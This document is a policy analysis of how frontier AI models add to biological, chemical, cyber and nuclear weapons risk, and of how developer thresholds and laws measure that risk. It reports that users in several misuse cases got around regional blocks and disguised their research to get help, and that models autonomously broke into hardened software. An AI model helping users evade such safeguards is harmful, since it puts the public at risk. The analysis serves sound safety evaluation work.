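Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It calls this a conservative choice because it is hard to be fully confident either way. But it concluded that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

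The first judgment concerns work that others have already done and described, where a model can go a long way by collecting and explaining published knowledge. The second concerns work that no source describes. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that Mythos 5.1 falls short there:

- **Ideas.** The model recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
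- **Strategic judgment.** It accepted the user's framing of a problem, made over-optimistic plans, and missed how errors add up over a long programme.
- **Technical calibration.** It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and made plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space.
- **Use of the literature.** It almost never invented a source, but it sometimes misreported what a real one had found.

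Only the last of these problems is mainly about information. Better prompting and software reduced them somewhat, but persistent effort did not remove the gaps in ideas and knowledge. On Anthropic's account, then, weak reasoning is the main thing keeping current models from replacing top experts. This is different from claiming that reasoning explains the help experts already get.

Biology experts again gave a median rating of 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The scores evidently depend a good deal on who is rating the model and what they ask it.

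A group of science fellows at Anthropic also tried to plan something new. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers considered the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic saw a similar pattern across its tests: users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others kept the errors in their work.

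Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be closer to the threshold for new weapons. It placed the model near that threshold and thought it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success. Chemistry experts rated the model at or near the level of a specialist, and testers found that it performed better the more scientific expertise its user had. But it recovered poorly when people pointed out its mistakes, and it sometimes carried out requests even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic restricted access to some of the biological abilities of both models, even though it judged that neither crossed the threshold.

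Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably does not replace top experts. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion, which rests largely on the opinions of a few people. Only three rated the model's help in chemistry. Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it commissioned one for the risk that AI automates AI research.

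These objections are serious, because outsiders can't easily check a judgment about "ideas" and "strategy", and the company making that judgment also sells the model. The testers mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat weaker at open-ended work. If so, the published ratings are too low. Anthropic has since released a successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the judgment about 5.1 does not describe the company's newest model.

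### Unfamiliar problems with a right answer

Models do much better on new problems when the goal is well defined. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics gave models unpublished measurements of biological sequences without saying what the measurements represented. The models had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

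Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of these people at prediction and 75% at design. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. The data were unpublished and unlabelled, so the model could not have remembered the answers. It had to find patterns, choose a method and test it. This is some of the clearest evidence of strong scientific reasoning in current models.

The comparison may understate what the model can do. The people had two to three hours, while the model had a limit of two hours and a million tokens. The outside reviewers estimated that the people's resources were worth two to ten times as much as the model's, and pointed out that models often improve with more computation. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a longer limit and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, it improved on every measure.

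A second Dyno task shows how reasoning affects the value of information. Models had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a protein shell used in gene therapy would still assemble. In some conditions they also received public data on a related but different version. Several older Claude models did worse with these data than without them, because the data were easy to misapply. Mythos 5 did about equally well either way, which Anthropic interprets as better scientific judgment. The older models' results show that more information can hurt a weak reasoner, which the formula K × R × H doesn't allow for.

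Problems that defeat experts remain much harder for models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a set of data-analysis problems that Anthropic gave to both models and a panel of experts:

| | Problems that experts could solve | The 23 that no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |

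Mythos Preview solved about twice as many of the ordinary problems as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and nearly six times as many of the hardest ones. We would expect this if reasoning matters more as problems get harder. But the two models also differ in knowledge. Anthropic is also unsure whether some of the 23 problems are solvable, so a few successes could be luck.

Agents can also produce new designs with little human help. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview designed harmless proteins in a series of 24-hour sessions, and about 35% of the designs worked. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get better results by guiding the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not test experts with and without Claude, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help an expert.

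The sequence tasks and the expert ratings are easier to reconcile if "reasoning" covers at least two abilities. The first is solving a problem someone has already defined, with data to learn from and a score to improve. The second is deciding which problem is worth solving and recognising when a plan is hopeless. Mythos 5.1 is excellent at the first and, on Anthropic's account, still poor at the second. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested on laboratory records showed the same split. Novices often can't supply the judgement these models lack, so they benefit less than experts from the models' ability to solve defined problems.

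### Who gains first?

Some people who work on biosecurity argue that uplift will appear among experts first, and that trials with novices will therefore give warning too late. An expert may need help with only one or two stages of a project, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Experts are also better at noticing bad advice.

A simple model shows what follows from the second point. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the model gives flawed advice on each step with probability e. The user catches and corrects a flaw with probability c, so the chance of getting through all ten is

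P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^10

Let the expert catch 80% of flaws and the novice 10%, and ignore manual skill:

| Share of advice that is flawed | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 54% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 63% |

When the share of flawed advice falls from 60% to 30%, the expert gains 26 points and the novice only 4. When it falls again to 5%, the expert gains 36 points and the novice 59. Experts benefit earlier, but novices gain more once the model is reliable enough not to need checking. A trial of novices using the model in the middle row would therefore look reassuring, even though the next improvement would raise their chances steeply.

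The numbers are invented, and a real novice would also struggle with the physical work. Still, the table fits the finding that users who can challenge a model catch more of its errors. It also suggests that whether reasoning helps experts or novices more will change as models improve. Experts benefit more while models have weak judgment, because users have to rely on their own, but the user's judgment would matter less with a model whose judgment was good.

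The main objection is that novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300,000 people with advanced training in biology and 150 million other adults, and that one person in a million in either group would attempt an attack. There would be 500 untrained would-be attackers for every trained one. If each trained attacker had a 5% chance of success and each untrained one had a 0.01% chance, the two groups would pose the same overall risk. A tiny increase in novices' chance of success could therefore add more risk than a large increase in experts' chance.

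The assumption of equal intent may be wrong, though. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letter attacks to a senior biodefence researcher. Two cases can't establish how common dangerous intent is among scientists, but they show that it isn't safe to study only novices. Trained attackers might also cause more harm per attempt.

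Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures uplift among experts. Such a trial would be difficult partly because experts differ far more than novices do. A researcher with three years of experience and one with twenty both count as experts, and a small trial could by chance put most of the veterans in one group. A crossover design would help by comparing each expert with themselves. Each would do one task with only the internet and another, equally hard task with both the internet and a model, and half would use the model first. To separate reasoning from information, the researchers could set some tasks inside each expert's speciality and others outside it. If the model helped only with tasks outside their speciality, information would be the more likely explanation.

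### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also offers evidence about who asks for help. It covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to espionage, and five of the cases concern biology. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the users in those five cases were scientists and that Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate.

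*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that researchers in two cases wanted help making dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Such work can serve vaccine development as well as weapons. Users in the five cases had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That makes the cases more suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country might do the same just to use a good research tool.

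The cases suggest that trained people, not only novices, want a model's help with sensitive biology. Anthropic concluded that "significant dual-use research efforts are associated with state actors of concern". Researchers in such efforts may already have the laboratories, colleagues and practical skill that sceptics say a model can't provide.

These cases are poor evidence of how common such users are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. A novice whose crude request is refused at once might never become a case, while a scientist who asks a long series of technical questions leaves much more to investigate. People who use open-weight models leave no records for a developer to examine.

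The cases also can't show uplift, because nobody knows whether Claude's answers improved these scientists' work or what they would have achieved without Claude, using the internet, their colleagues and other software. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic as saying that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". The users also had access only to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

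## Is the answer the same for cyberattacks and other weapons?

In biology, someone has to do the laboratory work, however well a model reasons. An attack on a computer network has no laboratory stage, so cybersecurity is a useful check on the biological findings. If a lack of hands-on skill limits misuse in biology, better reasoning should raise the risk faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. In the uplift scenario, the model works with a person and reduces the skill that person needs. In the autonomy scenario, it carries out the whole attack. Anthropic's definition of uplift covers only information and advice, so it doesn't include a model that does the work itself. An autonomous model supplies all three factors in the formula K × R × H, with H now meaning the model's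 own ability to operate software, so the user's skill hardly matters.

Much general cybersecurity knowledge is public. Textbooks teach the principles, and databases list known flaws. But the weakness in a particular network is often not written down, so an attacker has to find it.

### How quickly cyber ability rose

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has the longest public record of cyber results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025.

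The institute also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, it was 16 minutes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. At that rate,

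growth in one year = 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

An estimate from three months earlier had a doubling time of 8 months, which would mean growth of only 2.8 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them well, though only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are a harder test. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about twenty hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American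 models.

By December, the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

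These runs overstate what a member of the public could do to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

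### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026. In mid-2026, it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, explaining that the model could find flaws but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened (specially protected) targets by itself. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the next level, Critical, for its upcoming model Astra.

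The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September, confirms a rating of Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical risk. For cybersecurity, OpenAI calls a model Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity.
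- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI's main evidence came from tests on widely used software. Its experts gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

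The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and found no successful attacks on *fully* hardened targets. Astra also failed all seven of the company's hardest challenges. The rating therefore depends partly on how much protection counts as hardened, and on whether a few products can represent "many" critical systems. OpenAI's tests do show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws with very little human direction, a much stronger result than any in the biology trials.

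### Reasoning, tools or training on code?

Some of this success could come from memory. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because the model had seen historical flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one.

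But memory can't explain the results on newer material. OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and found two other flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, models had to figure out how privately written programs worked without seeing their source code. With four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%.

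*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has suggested cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Two findings are consistent with this. Time horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months on ordinary software tasks, close to the 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Moonshot's model also kept most of its offensive ability after the company removed cybersecurity data from its training.

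None of this evidence separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on code. A model that has practised on millions of programming problems has learned facts about software, habits for finding bugs and a general ability to solve problems, and all three can raise its scores on the cyber tests. Training aimed at security probably helps too, since OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

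Tools and computing time also contribute to a model's success. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites an experiment in which the software surrounding an open-weight model contributed a great deal to its results. The AI Security Institute allowed models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and found that they would probably have done better with more. Newer models gained most from a larger allowance, so extra computing time seems to help more when a model can use it well.

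Autonomy matters partly because attempts are cheap. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Someone limited to five attempts, perhaps because each takes weeks in a laboratory, would have only a 10% chance, and would need a 54% chance per attempt to reach 98%. A persistent agent can therefore do well in cybersecurity with fairly poor judgment, as long as it can tell when an attempt has worked, which is often obvious with software. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which real ones are not, and on a defended network each failure might raise an alarm. Good defences would make a cyberattack more like a laboratory project by limiting how many times the attacker can fail.

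### One model, two ratings

Both of Astra's ratings are for the same underlying model, so a difference in general reasoning can't explain why one is higher. Astra also does well on tests of general reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar tasks.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows the contrast better than the ratings do. These scores are in OpenAI's system card, which includes results from Irregular and SecureBio:

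| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Cyber: long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Biology: World-Class Bio (rare knowledge) | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Biology: handling human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology: predicting which altered protein shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
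| Biology: reproducing published biological AI models | 69% | 83% |

Success on the two cyber tests more than doubled, while most of the biology scores fell or barely changed. OpenAI uses the two prediction tests, among others, to look for Critical ability in biology. A perfect score on each is 1, and Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 on both.

Reproducing a published AI model counts as a biology task, but the work is programming, so an agent can run its code and see how well it performs. In the prediction tests, Astra could write and run code but couldn't check its answers against the hidden laboratory results. Whatever the subject, progress seems to have been fastest where a model could test its own work.

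*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as giving the same two ratings to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and notes that the model's scores on the more basic biological tests fell slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" in biology and no distinct increase in capability.

These results count against the view that better general reasoning raises every kind of catastrophic risk by a similar amount. Reasoning may still matter in biology, where a shortage of experimental data or manual skill could be hiding its effect. Reasoning may also be partly specific to a subject, and training on code may have improved Astra's reasoning about software more than its reasoning about living things.

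The ratings are a poor measure of the size of the gap because OpenAI defines the levels separately for each domain. A Critical rating in cybersecurity depends on what a model can do alone, while a High rating in biology depends on whether it can meaningfully help novices. A model rated Critical in cybersecurity is not necessarily more dangerous overall than one rated High in biology, since the worst biological attack could kill far more people.

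### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

There is much less evidence on the remaining weapons. OpenAI puts chemical and biological risk in one category and judges both with biology tests because it says biological threats could be more severe. Astra's High rating therefore doesn't directly measure its ability in chemistry. In Amazon's planning trial, the model often gave expert-level chemistry instruction, but this did not lead to technically better plans, so a lack of information did not seem to be the main obstacle to writing one. Anyone carrying out such a plan would also need ingredients whose trade governments restrict under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

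Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which secrecy still matters. Governments keep much of the design information classified, so a model is less likely to have learned it from public text, and a user can't simply look it up. A model that reasons well might reconstruct some of what is missing. But neither information nor reasoning supplies the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a weapon also requires. States guard these materials closely, and producing them takes large industrial facilities.

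A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It involves fewer secrets than a nuclear weapon, but obtaining the material is again a major obstacle. Amazon's trial found meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons, and its participants only had to write plans. The trial therefore shows that a model can improve the part of the project that depends on information and reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model can help someone obtain the material.

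The limits for cyber and biological threats in the table below come from OpenAI's assessment of Astra, including Irregular's tests. The limits for nuclear and radiological weapons reflect the general view among nuclear security specialists, not tests of AI models.

| Domain | OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra | Main limiting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Fully hardened targets |
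| Known biological threats | High | Laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting |
| New biological threats | Below Critical | Original ideas and biological design |
| Chemical weapons | High, judged from biology tests | None named separately |
| Nuclear weapons | No rating | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Radiological weapons | No rating | Radioactive material |

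## How should risk thresholds reflect the distinction?

GPT-6 Astra's High rating for biology depends on how OpenAI defines "High", and that definition also determines which safeguards the model needs. A badly chosen threshold could leave a dangerous model without safeguards or keep biologists from using a harmless one.

The three leading developers all define their biological thresholds by who could cause what harm with a model's help, not by the information it holds or how well it reasons. The distinction between information and reasoning matters later, when a developer chooses tests for whether a model has reached a threshold and safeguards to apply if it has.

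### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against what novices could do without the model, assuming unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

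AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices in a country wanted to make a weapon, the lower figure would probably mean none succeeded. There is also a gap between the High and Critical levels, because High concerns novices and known threats while Critical mostly concerns experts and new threats. If experts benefit from models first, a model could give a trained virologist a lot of help with a known weapon before reaching either level.

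These definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still applied the existing framework in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain potentially catastrophic weapons and deploy them. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs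 from top programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams that already had expert support, and Anthropic considers the change a clarification. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) says the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. But a model that made a team of experts twice as fast without replacing any of them might have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. The new wording puts more weight on original ideas and judgment, which Anthropic found lacking in Mythos 5.1.

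Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

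Google classifies users by their resources instead of their training, so its levels cover both a beginner and a virologist working alone on a small budget. Neither level's definition includes reasoning. The framework lists it with agency, tool use and scientific understanding among the general abilities that Google evaluates when it assesses risk.

### What the laws add

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks developers to consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could have, which roughly matches Sandbrink's distinction between access and ceiling. Developers then set their own risk tiers based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance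 Framework*, a compliance document, uses the same two ideas to define the risk from cyberattacks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. That includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. OpenAI sets a higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

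SB 53 also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion therefore covers a model that recites a public document, but it might not cover one that diagnoses a fault no document describes. In effect, the law applies an internet-only control to information but not to reasoning. The exclusion is hard to apply when a model combines public facts from forty papers into one clear plan that isn't itself public.

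| Threshold or rule | Whom the model helps | Outcome | Information or reasoning? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with basic technical training | Known threats | Neither | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or no human at all | New threats, or the full process for a regulated or new one | Neither | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Potentially catastrophic weapons | Neither | Not stated |
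| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams with recent PhDs | New weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Expertise, which combines both | Best models of 2023 |
| Google's critical level | People with low to medium resources | Additional severe harm | Neither | No generative AI |
| EU code | Malicious actors | Lower barriers or greater impact | Neither | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Excludes public information | Sources other than AI models |

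Most of these definitions describe a form of uplift, which is sensible because a weapon does the same harm whether its maker relied on a model's memory or its reasoning. But uplift is hard to observe directly, so developers rely heavily on tests of the model alone.

### A threshold on knowledge scores

A rule could require developers to add safeguards whenever a model matches experts on a test like the Virology Capabilities Test. It would be easy to apply, and developers would have an answer within days of finishing a model. A fixed score would also leave less room for discretion. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

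A knowledge threshold makes most sense if rare information is what would-be attackers lack. Even if they lack something else, a low score on a knowledge test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, so the test could quickly clear weaker models.

The main drawback is false alarms. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. That summer, in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with access to models of the same generation did no better overall than novices with only the internet. A threshold at the level of top virologists would have required safeguards before there was any sign that models helped novices finish laboratory work.

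Once nearly every new frontier model is above the line, the threshold can't separate models that add a little risk from those that add a lot. The first alarm can still fairly be defended on the grounds that a threshold should warn early and that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held those novices back.

Knowledge tests can also miss a danger. If a developer filtered biology out of the training data, the model would score badly when answering from memory. That low score would be falsely reassuring if the model could still search the web and reason about what it found. A test meant to clear models should therefore give them the same search tools their users will have.

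### A threshold on general reasoning

A reasoning threshold would cover a model that became more dangerous without learning more biology. This is its main advantage, because developers now improve models largely by training them on mathematics and code. Developers would also find it harder to avoid the threshold by removing sensitive documents from the training data.

Some laws already use training computation as a crude measure of general ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Training computation is easy to check, but it doesn't include the computation a reasoning model uses when it answers, so a model can get better at hard problems without its training total changing.

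Direct tests of reasoning would avoid that problem, but the threshold would be hard to set. Astra is far ahead of earlier models in mathematics and cybersecurity, while most of its biology scores barely differ from those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold low enough to catch every model that might help with a weapon would also catch many that are mainly good at mathematics. A higher threshold would reduce those false alarms, but a model could become able to help with a weapon before reaching it.

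For example, suppose that in the earlier formula one model has K = 0.9 and R = 0.3 on a desk-based task, and another has K = 0.3 and R = 0.6. A user of the first succeeds 27% of the time and a user of the second 18%. A threshold at R = 0.5 would flag only the second model, although the first is more useful to an attacker.

Scientific reasoning in biology is a better target for thresholds than general reasoning, but tests of it are at an early stage. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design and carry out several weeks of harmless laboratory work in a simulation, including recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. In another, two leading experts in pandemic science gave the model short, open-ended prompts to look for dangerous new ideas, and concluded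 that it was weak at this kind of open-ended thinking. Their opinion is useful evidence about that model, but it would be hard to turn into a threshold that other teams could apply consistently.

General reasoning scores are more useful for deciding when to test a model again. Google considers performance on general benchmarks when deciding whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. A large improvement in mathematics can then lead to new biology tests without automatically requiring new restrictions on biologists. This approach seems right to me only if the biology tests include reasoning, since otherwise the new round would test knowledge of the same facts again.

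### A threshold on measured uplift

An uplift threshold would require safeguards when a trial showed that a specified group did sufficiently better with a model than without it. This type of threshold is closest to the developers' definitions. Evaluators wouldn't need to settle whether information or reasoning was responsible, because the trial measures their combined effect. Facts that people could easily have found without the model also wouldn't count toward the threshold.

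The price is cost and delay. Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and we want an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubles that rate. With the usual two-sided 5% standard, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n is about 430, so the trial would need about 860 people. At Active Site's cost per participant, that comes to about $11 million. Active Site's much smaller trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out about six months later.

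No realistic trial could detect small effects. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000 to succeed, researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Yet an effect of that size could matter if enough people tried.

A threshold based on how much a model helps novices could miss a model that already helps experts. Setting a threshold for experts would require a kind of laboratory trial that nobody appears to have published.

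These drawbacks suggest using the methods in sequence. Cheap tests of both knowledge and scientific reasoning could trigger temporary safeguards, and an uplift trial could then show whether to keep, strengthen or relax them. Google's framework has something like the first step, an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The second step is the weak point, because if no trial follows, temporary safeguards become permanent on the basis of a test score alone, and if the trial takes a year, its result will apply to a model that few people still use. Smaller trials on the tasks where novices fail would be faster but would provide less evidence about whether anyone could finish a whole project.

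### What forecasters expect

The harm from a late warning depends on how much risk a more capable model adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

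The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If they stayed constant, these annual risks would add up to about 3% and 14% over ten years. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the experts are right, waiting a year for a trial before adding any safeguards would put many lives at risk.

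*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found that AI models had already matched the virologists, which most of the study's participants had not expected until after 2030.

The current risk isn't necessarily 1.5%. The experts were judging a future in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, so their answers may reflect other things they associated with rapid progress. They may also have assumed that a model that does well on the test has practical skill, which it can lack.

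A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the risk of a similar outbreak, including an accidental one. Although o3 had matched the virologists months earlier, the median answer was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results of Active Site's trial. The two surveys had different participants and are only loosely comparable, but the second group evidently did not conclude from a test score alone that the risk was several times higher.

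Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk given different results from a future trial. If 25% of novices with models and 5% of those without completed the core laboratory tasks, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half of the novices with models succeeded, it was 1.3%. The forecasters treated measured uplift as important evidence, but they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' success. That makes sense if causing an epidemic depends on many things besides laboratory skill, including the intention to cause one.

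All these figures are opinions about an event with few precedents. The middle half of the forecasts in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. These figures are more useful for comparing possible warning signs than for setting a precise level of acceptable risk.

### Blocking a subject or limiting an ability

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions as a precaution, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It did so because it had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. Waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

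Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a classifier identifies a restricted biology task, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. The user may still get information from Opus 5, but loses any extra help Fable 5 could have given. The arrangement therefore limits access to the stronger model's abilities more than it limits access to information about biology. This makes sense if the added risk comes from better reasoning, though Fable 5 may also know more.

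The first version of the classifier blocked many harmless questions. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. People could then use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

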